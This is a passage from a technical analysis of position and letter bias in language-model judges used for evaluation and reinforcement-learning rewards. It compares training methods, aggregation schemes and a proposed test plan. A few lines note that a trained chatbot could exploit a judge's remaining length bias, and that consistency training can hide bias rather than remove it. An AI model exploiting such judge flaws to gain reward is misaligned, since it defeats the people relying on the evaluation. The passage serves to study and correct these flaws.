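If the judge's position bias differs between the two orders, the formula no longer holds, and the gap shows only that order still affected the verdicts. Publishing the share of verdicts that favored the first response would have shown the direction of the bias directly.

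### Places and letters

An ordinary order swap changes both the position and the letter of each response. J1, J4R and PA-GRPO all train on such swaps, so their rewards can't distinguish a judge that prefers the first position from one that prefers the letter A.

Adding a term λ for the pull of the letter A lets the earlier model of content (θ) and position (β) include both position bias and letter bias. A positive θ favours response X over response Y. The last two columns use θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = −1.

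| Layout | Log-odds of choosing X | Example | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first as A, Y second as B | 2θ + 2β + 2λ | 1 | 73% |
| Y first as A, X second as B (ordinary swap) | 2θ − 2β − 2λ | 1 | 73% |
| X first as B, Y second as A (letters only) | 2θ + 2β − 2λ | 5 | 99% |
| Y first as B, X second as A (places only) | 2θ − 2β + 2λ | −3 | 5% |

This judge passes the ordinary swap perfectly. But when the answers switch positions and keep their letters, its chance of choosing X drops from 73% to 5%. It has a strong bias towards the first position and an equally strong bias against the letter A, and the two always cancel in the training layout.

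A reward based on ordinary swaps constrains only the sum β + λ. Training can bring that sum to zero by removing both pulls or by making them cancel each other, and both solutions earn the same reward.

### PA-GRPO with places and letters separated

The PA-GRPO researchers tested their trained Llama judge in all of these layouts. The table gives its consistency between the original layout and each changed one.

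| Benchmark | Both change (as in training) | Only letters change | Only places change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| RewardBench | 82.7% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| JudgeBench | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% |

On MT-Bench and RewardBench, the steadiness carries over well. On JudgeBench, the judge changed its choice on more than half of the pairs when only the places changed. It was steadier when the letters moved too, which is what the model predicts if a pull from the letter partly cancels a larger pull from the place. (The published accuracy for the ordinary swap on JudgeBench is impossibly high, as noted earlier, but the other two rows are consistent with the identity.)

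The results on PreferenceBench come closest to the hidden bias in the example. The judge rarely flipped in the ordinary swap, but it flipped on over a third of pairs when only the letters were swapped and on a third when only the responses' positions were. Accuracy also fell, from an average of 86.2% over the ordinary swap to about 75% over each of the others. If the judge was about 86% accurate in the original layout, it must have been about 63% accurate in the unfamiliar ones.

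This drop has another possible explanation. A judge used to seeing A first might pick the better response but write the wrong letter, because it calls the first response A regardless of its label in the prompt. If it did this on about three pairs in ten in the unfamiliar layouts, its accuracy and consistency would both be about 64%, close to the published results. The errors would then come from failing to read the labels rather than from a preference for a position or a letter.

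The multiple-choice results lend this some support. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, accuracy was 32.1% under the ordinary reordering but 22.0% when only the letters moved, below the 25% expected from guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.7%. But neither explanation accounts for the good results on MT-Bench, where the labels were just as unfamiliar.

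The bigger limitation is that the researchers ran these tests only on the trained judge. Its 62.8% consistency on PreferenceBench might be a large improvement over the untrained model or no improvement. The results show that the trained judge is sensitive to the layout, but not how much of its training carried over.

### Balanced flips and a rewritten prompt

The paper's appendix does test the untrained model, and the trained judge with a rewritten prompt, on two other measures. One of them, RStd, is the standard deviation of the judge's accuracy across the correct letters. With two letters, the usual formula gives half the difference between the judge's accuracy when A is right and when B is right. When every pair appears in both orders, that difference equals the lean, so doubling RStd gives the size of the lean but not its direction.

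| Benchmark | Untrained: flips / lean | GRPO: flips / lean | PA-GRPO: flips / lean | PA-GRPO, rewritten prompt: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 74.8 / 72.8 | 19.4 / 7.2 | 12.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 |
| JudgeBench | 65.2 / 43.2 | 43.9 / 12.0 | 41.7 / 18.4 | 17.2 |
| PreferenceBench | 77.4 / 77.2 | 14.9 / 11.4 | 12.8 / 9.6 | 11.0 |
| RewardBench | 68.5 / 66.2 | 23.1 / 4.8 | 17.3 / 3.8 | 3.2 |

Before training, the model answered without reasoning, and nearly every flip on three of the benchmarks favored the same slot. After training, the flips on MT-Bench and RewardBench were split fairly evenly between the two slots. On JudgeBench, PA-GRPO left a larger lean toward one slot than ordinary GRPO did.

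The researchers take the similar results under the rewritten prompt as a sign that the improvement isn't tied to one template. That is a fair conclusion about the lean, but the appendix gives no flip rates for the new prompt. The rewritten prompt is also only a mild change, since it keeps the letters A and B and the same output tags, and it partly helps the judge by telling it to disregard order and labels.

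A judge with a small average lean can still depend on order, as the results for UniBias, a comparison method in the same paper, show. UniBias finds attention heads and other components inside the model that push it towards particular labels, then masks them. On JudgeBench, this cut Llama's lean to about 10 points, lower than PA-GRPO's. But the masked model flipped on 77% of pairs, more than chance alone can explain, so order was still deciding many of these verdicts, towards the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

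### More than two options

PA-GRPO's multiple-choice experiments come closer to testing on unseen orders. Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers trained on five of them and tested on all 24, measuring how often the model gave its most common answer to each question. For Llama on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, the rate was 68.9% before training, 77.9% after ordinary GRPO and 81.9% after PA-GRPO. On GPQA, the rates were 40.0%, 55.6% and 57.2%.

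Training used only five of the 24 orders, so some of the steadiness must extend to the other 19, unless the gains on the trained five were implausibly large. Most of the steadiness came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Separate results for the trained and untrained orders would have measured the transfer directly.

Position can matter even when the judge reads only one response. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to score a text against a rubric that described each score from 1 to 5. They listed the scores in ten orders, so each score appeared in each place twice. A model unaffected by order would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, given the same prompts, chose the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.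 GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for every place.

A separate effect appeared when a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once. Changing the order of the criteria shifted the average score on one criterion by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion.

These shifts can change which response wins. The researchers ranked four responses to each request twice, once by scores averaged over ten rubric orders and once by scores from ten runs of the standard order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the model and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average lean, changed its top response on 21% to 38% of requests. Some of these changes may come from ties. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same whole-number score when the order is repeated,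 so two of the four responses will often share the highest score.

Telling the models to ignore the order of the options reduced the average strength of the effect by only 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by only 8%. Giving two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

As far as the study describes, none of these six models was trained with a consistency reward for pairwise verdicts, so the results don't show whether such a reward would help with rubrics. There is little reason to expect that it would, since swapping two responses leaves the order of the criteria unchanged. A pairwise judge that reads a list of criteria could give the same verdict after every response swap and still change it when the list is reordered.

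### Scores, ties and other languages

Whitehouse and colleagues trained separate 8B judges to give a verdict, a score for each response, or both. The judges' consistent accuracies on JudgeBench were almost identical, at 42.0%, 41.7% and 41.4%, so the output format seems to matter little when it is the same in training and testing. One way to test transfer would be to ask for scores from the judge trained to give verdicts.

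J4R's prompt leaves out ties, and PA-GRPO's asks for a single letter, A or B. A judge that can declare ties could look consistent by calling every close pair a tie in both orders. Its flip rate would fall even if position still decided every pair on which it picked a winner. The trainer should therefore measure the tie rate and the accuracy on clearly labeled pairs as well as the flip rate.

One of J1's test sets contains human preferences in more than 121 languages, but Whitehouse and colleagues tested each pair in only one random order, so the results can't show whether verdicts flip when the order is swapped. The PA-GRPO paper lists its focus on English benchmarks as a limitation.

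### A test plan

A useful test compares at least three judges: the untrained model, a judge trained with an accuracy reward, and a judge trained with the consistency reward on the same pairs for the same number of updates. Without the second judge, the trainer can't tell what the consistency reward contributed. Each kind of training needs about three runs, since J1's position bias may have reversed direction by chance during training.

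The test pairs should have reliable labels, resemble those the judge will later compare, and come from requests that appear nowhere in training.

| Format | Number of pairs | What changes between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary swap | 2,000 | Places and letters together, as in training |
| Letters only | The same 2,000 | Each response keeps its place |
| Places only | The same 2,000 | Each response keeps its letter |
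| Neutral names | 600 | Places, with random names such as Birch and Maple for the responses |
| Scores | 600 | Places, with a score out of ten for each response |
| Ties allowed | 600 | Places, with a tie as a third verdict |
| Separate turns | 600 | Which response arrives in the first message |
| Another language | 600 | Places and letters, with the whole prompt translated |
| Criteria list | 600 | The order of the criteria only |
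| Three responses | 600 sets of three | The order of the responses, over all six orders |

If a quarter of the pairs flip for only one of the two judges compared, the 95% margin on the difference in their flip rates is 2.2 points with 2,000 pairs and 4.0 points with 600. The smaller sets can't show slight differences between formats, but they will show whether a judge has lost its consistency. For mean accuracy, 2,000 pairs give a margin of about 1.5 points if half the pairs change by one verdict. That margin is too wide to confirm most of the gains calculated for J1, J4R and PA-GRPO.

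Two controls make the results easier to interpret. The same-order repeat described earlier measures how many reversals come from noise. The trainer should also test the judge in every format on 100 pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and an answer to a different question. A moderate bias towards a position or letter won't change these verdicts, but a judge that misreads the labels will still get some of them wrong. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 such pairs, its true error rate on them is probably below 3%.

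Flip rates start at different levels in different formats, so the proportional fall is the fairest comparison. For example, if the flip rate in the ordinary swap is 30% with the accuracy reward and 15% with the consistency reward, that is a proportional fall of 50%.

| Result in the held-out formats | Mean accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates also roughly halve | Above the untrained judge's combined votes | Less position bias and better judgement |
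| Flip rates also roughly halve | Level with the combined votes | Less position bias, same judgement |
| Flip rates barely fall, and obvious pairs remain correct | Either | Bias hidden in the training format |
| Flip rates barely fall, and obvious pairs go wrong | Lower in the new formats | Judge can't read the new format, so the test is inconclusive |

The trainer can call the bias removed only if swapping the answers reverses the verdict no more often than repeating the same prompt does, and the judge shows no measurable preference for a position or a letter. Halving the flip rate in every format would not meet this standard. A mixed outcome is quite likely, given that PA-GRPO's judge held up well on MT-Bench but did badly on PreferenceBench. The trainer should then report each format separately, because an average would hide a failure in one of them.

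The length tests from the previous section belong in the same evaluation, since a judge could pass the position tests in every format by always choosing the longer response. A format is no longer held out once the trainer has used its results to choose between training runs, so it helps to keep one or two formats unused until the final judge is ready.

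## Using a judge that still changes its verdict

After consistency training, small judges such as J1 and J4R still change their verdict on roughly 20–30% of difficult pairs when the order of the responses is swapped. Anyone using such a judge has to decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree.

### What to do with a 25% flip rate

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs. It is right in both orders on 550, wrong in both on 200, and flips its verdict on the other 250, so its mean accuracy across the two orders is 67.5%. For the table, we assume that averaging or voting settles 60% of the flips correctly and that a stronger judge is right on 80% of them.

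| Method | Judge calls | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1,000 | 675 | 0 | 325 |
| Both orders, a flip counts as a tie | 2,000 | 550 | 250 | 200 |
| Both orders, a third call settles flips | 2,250 | 675 | 0 | 325 |
| Both orders, averaged probabilities | 2,000 | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Eight votes in each order | 16,000 | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Both orders, flips go to a stronger judge | 2,000, plus 250 to the stronger judge | 750 | 0 | 250 |

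Counting a flip as a tie doubles the number of judge calls without raising the score. With half credit for ties, the judge still scores 67.5%. But the user now knows which verdicts to distrust, and 73% of the 750 that didn't flip are correct.

A third call is wasted if position decides the pair, because the judge will repeat whichever verdict it gave in that order before.

Abstaining and sending the flips to a stronger judge or a person gives the best result here, but it can't correct the 200 pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders, so accuracy would be 80% even if every second opinion were correct. If the stronger judge costs ten times as much per call, the total cost equals that of 4,500 ordinary calls, compared with 10,000 for sending every pair to the stronger judge once.

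### Averaging before deciding

Averaging a judge's probabilities for the two responses across both orders goes back to early work on AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023, and trained a reward model on the averages. A pair might therefore have the label 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a definite winner.

When swapping the order changes the judge's verdict, averaging its probabilities from the two orders can still show which response it prefers. If the judge gives a response a 95% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the verdicts conflict, but the average of 67.5% favours that response. In the earlier model of content (θ) and position (β), the average always favours the response that the judge prefers on content.

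Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the benefit on untrained judges. With ties allowed, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined finished verdicts and 73.1% when they combined probabilities first. Both methods use the same two calls. Part of this gain depends on the tie option, since accuracy rose less, from 68.9% to 74.2%, when the prompt allowed only two verdicts. GPT-4o, which had much less position bias, gained only 0.3 points with ties allowed.

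The method requires access to the probabilities of the verdict tokens, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Written reasoning and extreme position bias

Averaging works less well when the judge is nearly certain in both orders, which happens more often when it writes out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues scored the judge's preference for the same response from 0 to 1 in each order. They averaged the differences between the two scores and also the squared differences, which give more weight to large contradictions.

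For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, omitting the reasoning raised the average difference from 0.108 to 0.132 but lowered the average squared difference from 0.100 to 0.056. With reasoning, the two numbers are almost equal, so nearly all the differences were close to 0 or 1, meaning the judge either kept its preference or reversed it completely. Without reasoning, its preferences changed more on average, but there were fewer large changes.

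Some judges are better off keeping their reasoning. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, even with averaged probabilities. In the PA-GRPO experiments, the same model flipped its verdict far less often when it reasoned first.

The result matters to anyone who wants to save calls by checking only uncertain verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a system that accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger judge. A judge that completely reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped may be confident in both orders, so its confidence in one order may not reveal the reversal.

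A stronger judge may also repeat the cheap judge's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models gave the same wrong answer as a cheaper judge in 96–97% of 252 verdicts on its confident errors. The task was rubric scoring, and some labels may have been wrong. Still, it is optimistic to assume a second judge could correct most of the 200 stable errors in the example, even if it saw them.

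### Voting in both orders

Taking the majority verdict over repeated samples reduces random variation, but sampling only one order can make position bias worse. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other. A single verdict in the weak order is wrong 70% of the time, and the majority of 16 votes in that order is wrong about 93% of the time. With eight votes in each order, the vote is right about 76% of the time, wrong 8%, and tied 15%.

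The published gains from voting are modest for the number of calls. On PPE Correctness, 32 votes raised the accuracy of Whitehouse and colleagues' 8B judge from 59.2% to 61.9%, and that of their 70B judge from 72.9% to 73.7%. Both judges used a single random order per pair. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that five votes raised Rubric-ARM's average over its test sets from 74.8% to 76.2%.

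*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) varies the judge and the rubric as well as the order. Five judges assess each item in both orders with three rubrics, which takes 30 calls per item. That may be practical for checking a benchmark, but it would take a lot of compute to do for every reward in a training run.

### What random order hides

Showing the judge each pair once, in random order, takes one call per pair and gives neither response a systematic advantage from its position. But the judge's overall accuracy can then hide its bias. In the Rubric-ARM paper's tests, the open-weight judge RRM-7B compared responses that differed in whether they followed explicit instructions. It was right on 29.6% of pairs in one fixed order and 75.8% when every pair was swapped. In random order it was right on 51.0%, about the same as guessing, even though the order changed whether it was right on at least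 46% of the pairs.

Random errors partly cancel in an average over many comparisons, so a judge can be more useful for ranking systems than for deciding a single pair. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on about 4,000 comparisons each. Agreement on individual verdicts was weak, with a median kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The rankings of nine systems agreed better, but the median judge still ordered about 6 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people.

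### When the verdict is a reward

Position bias also adds noise to the training of any model that receives the verdicts as rewards. Suppose a chatbot writes eight equally good drafts, and a judge that always picks the first response compares each with the same reference answer. If the order is random, four drafts might be shown first and earn a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0. GRPO would give the winning drafts an advantage of +1 and the losing drafts −1, so the chatbot would learn to imitate four drafts and avoid the other four despite their equal quality.

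Over many groups, these random pushes cancel out because a draft's slot doesn't depend on its content. But they make each update noisier, and comparisons whose verdict flips with the order provide no information about quality, since each response wins half the time. The most information is lost when the chatbot's drafts are about as good as the reference.

Running both orders gives all eight drafts a reward of 0.5, so the group produces no update. In general, let a be the chance that the judge picks a draft when it comes first, and b the chance when it comes second. Two verdicts in independently chosen random orders have the same average reward as one verdict in each order, but their variance is higher by

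(a − b)²/8

For the judge that always picks the first response, running both orders reduces the variance from 0.125 to zero. A trainer who can make two calls should therefore use the second to judge the same pair in the opposite order.

In Rubric-ARM's method for online reinforcement learning, the judge compares each draft with a reference in both orders, and the draft gets a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. An appendix describes random order instead, so it is unclear which one the experiments used. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this judge's rewards raised its average score on instruction-following and chat benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when another judge, RM-R1, supplied the rewards. The paper doesn't compare one order with two for the same judge, so it can't show how much the second order helps the trained model.

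Averaging also leaves any bias that moves with the response, such as length bias, for the chatbot to exploit.

### Scoring each response alone

A pointwise judge reads one response at a time, so the order of two responses can't affect its scores. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same 22,000 pairs they used for their pairwise judges. They split each pair into two prompts and had the judge give each response a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The judge received a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score.

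Scoring each response separately takes two calls for two responses, the same as running a pairwise judge in both orders. For ten responses, it takes ten calls, whereas judging every pair in both orders takes 90.

In the table, a pointwise tie and a pairwise flip each get half credit. The last two columns follow from the published results, assuming every output was readable. The 8B pairwise judge is the one trained with the joint reward, while the 70B pairwise judge trained on both orders with an ordinary accuracy reward.

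| Benchmark | Judge | Consistent accuracy | Flips or ties | Wrong | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 8B pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| JudgeBench | 8B pairwise | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 58.4% |
| JudgeBench | 8B pointwise | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% |
| PPE Correctness | 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.2% |
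| PPE Correctness | 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench | 70B pairwise | 60.0% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 70.3% |
| JudgeBench | 70B pointwise | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 68.3% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge outperforms the pairwise one on consistent accuracy. This measure favours the pointwise judge, which has to rank each pair correctly only once, while the pairwise judge has to do so in both orders. At 8B on PPE Correctness, the pointwise judge's share of undecided pairs was 19.3 percentage points lower. About half of that difference went to right answers and half to wrong ones, so the two judges get almost the same score if an undecided pair earns half credit.

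The pointwise judge has no clear advantage at 70B either. On JudgeBench, both types have a consistent accuracy of 60.0%. The pairwise judge is two points ahead with half credit, but that difference is too small to mean much on 350 pairs.

### Breaking ties

Ties can be a serious problem when responses are close in quality. On PPE's human preference pairs, the 70B pointwise judge scored only 50.6%, with ties counted as errors. Averaging 32 scores for each response, which takes 64 calls per pair, raised this to 65.1% and raised its score on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. The 70B pairwise judge with 32 votes scored higher on the preference pairs (67.0%) but lower on PPE Correctness (73.7%).

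If the trainer can see the judge's probabilities, it can break ties with less compute by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. Suppose the judge gives two responses a 70% chance of a 7, but gives the first a 30% chance of an 8 and the second a 30% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but their average scores are 7.3 and 6.7.

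Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B score RewardBench responses on a nine-point scale without written reasoning, and its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs. Comparing the average scores instead picked the better response on 69% of those ties and raised overall accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%, without extra calls. A 99-point scale helped less, since the most likely scores still tied on 24% of pairs.

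Lee and colleagues also used probability-weighted scores directly as rewards, without a separate reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained with a reward model. This result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring each response on its own, because the judge could also score new drafts directly rather than through a reward model trained on older drafts.

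### Direct comparison on reasoning problems

The case for direct comparison is stronger when responses contain long chains of reasoning. If two solutions reach different answers, a judge that sees both can look for the step where they diverge and check it. A pointwise judge has to find the mistake without a second solution for comparison. Xu and colleagues built J4R for this kind of comparison.

On RewardBench's reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judged more accurately when they saw both responses together than when they scored each one alone. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 93.6% when it named the better response and 88.0% when it scored each response alone. Llama-3.1-8B reached 87.6% when it scored both responses in one prompt and 81.9% when it scored them separately. Both methods use two calls per pair, because the pairwise results average both orders.

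However, Llama did worse than its pointwise version when it had to name a winner directly, reaching at most 78.3%. Asking a small judge for two scores in the same prompt may let it benefit from comparing the answers while giving a more informative output. The mixed J1 results on JudgeBench also suggest that direct comparison doesn't always improve judgement, even on difficult problems.

### Changing the attention

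Another approach is to change how the model processes the two responses. In an ordinary language model, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so tokens in the second response can use information from the first, but not the reverse. The two responses also have different position numbers.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) introduces PINE, which lets the responses attend to each other while keeping the usual order within each one. PINE positions the responses by importance scores calculated from the model's attention, regardless of which came first. The paper proves that if the inputs to this attention step don't depend on the order of the responses, its outputs don't either.

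The guarantee doesn't cover a preference for the letter A or B, which can still affect the verdict if each response's letter changes in the swap. The method also requires access to the model's internals. In a pilot version that added up attention scores, position bias turned into length bias.
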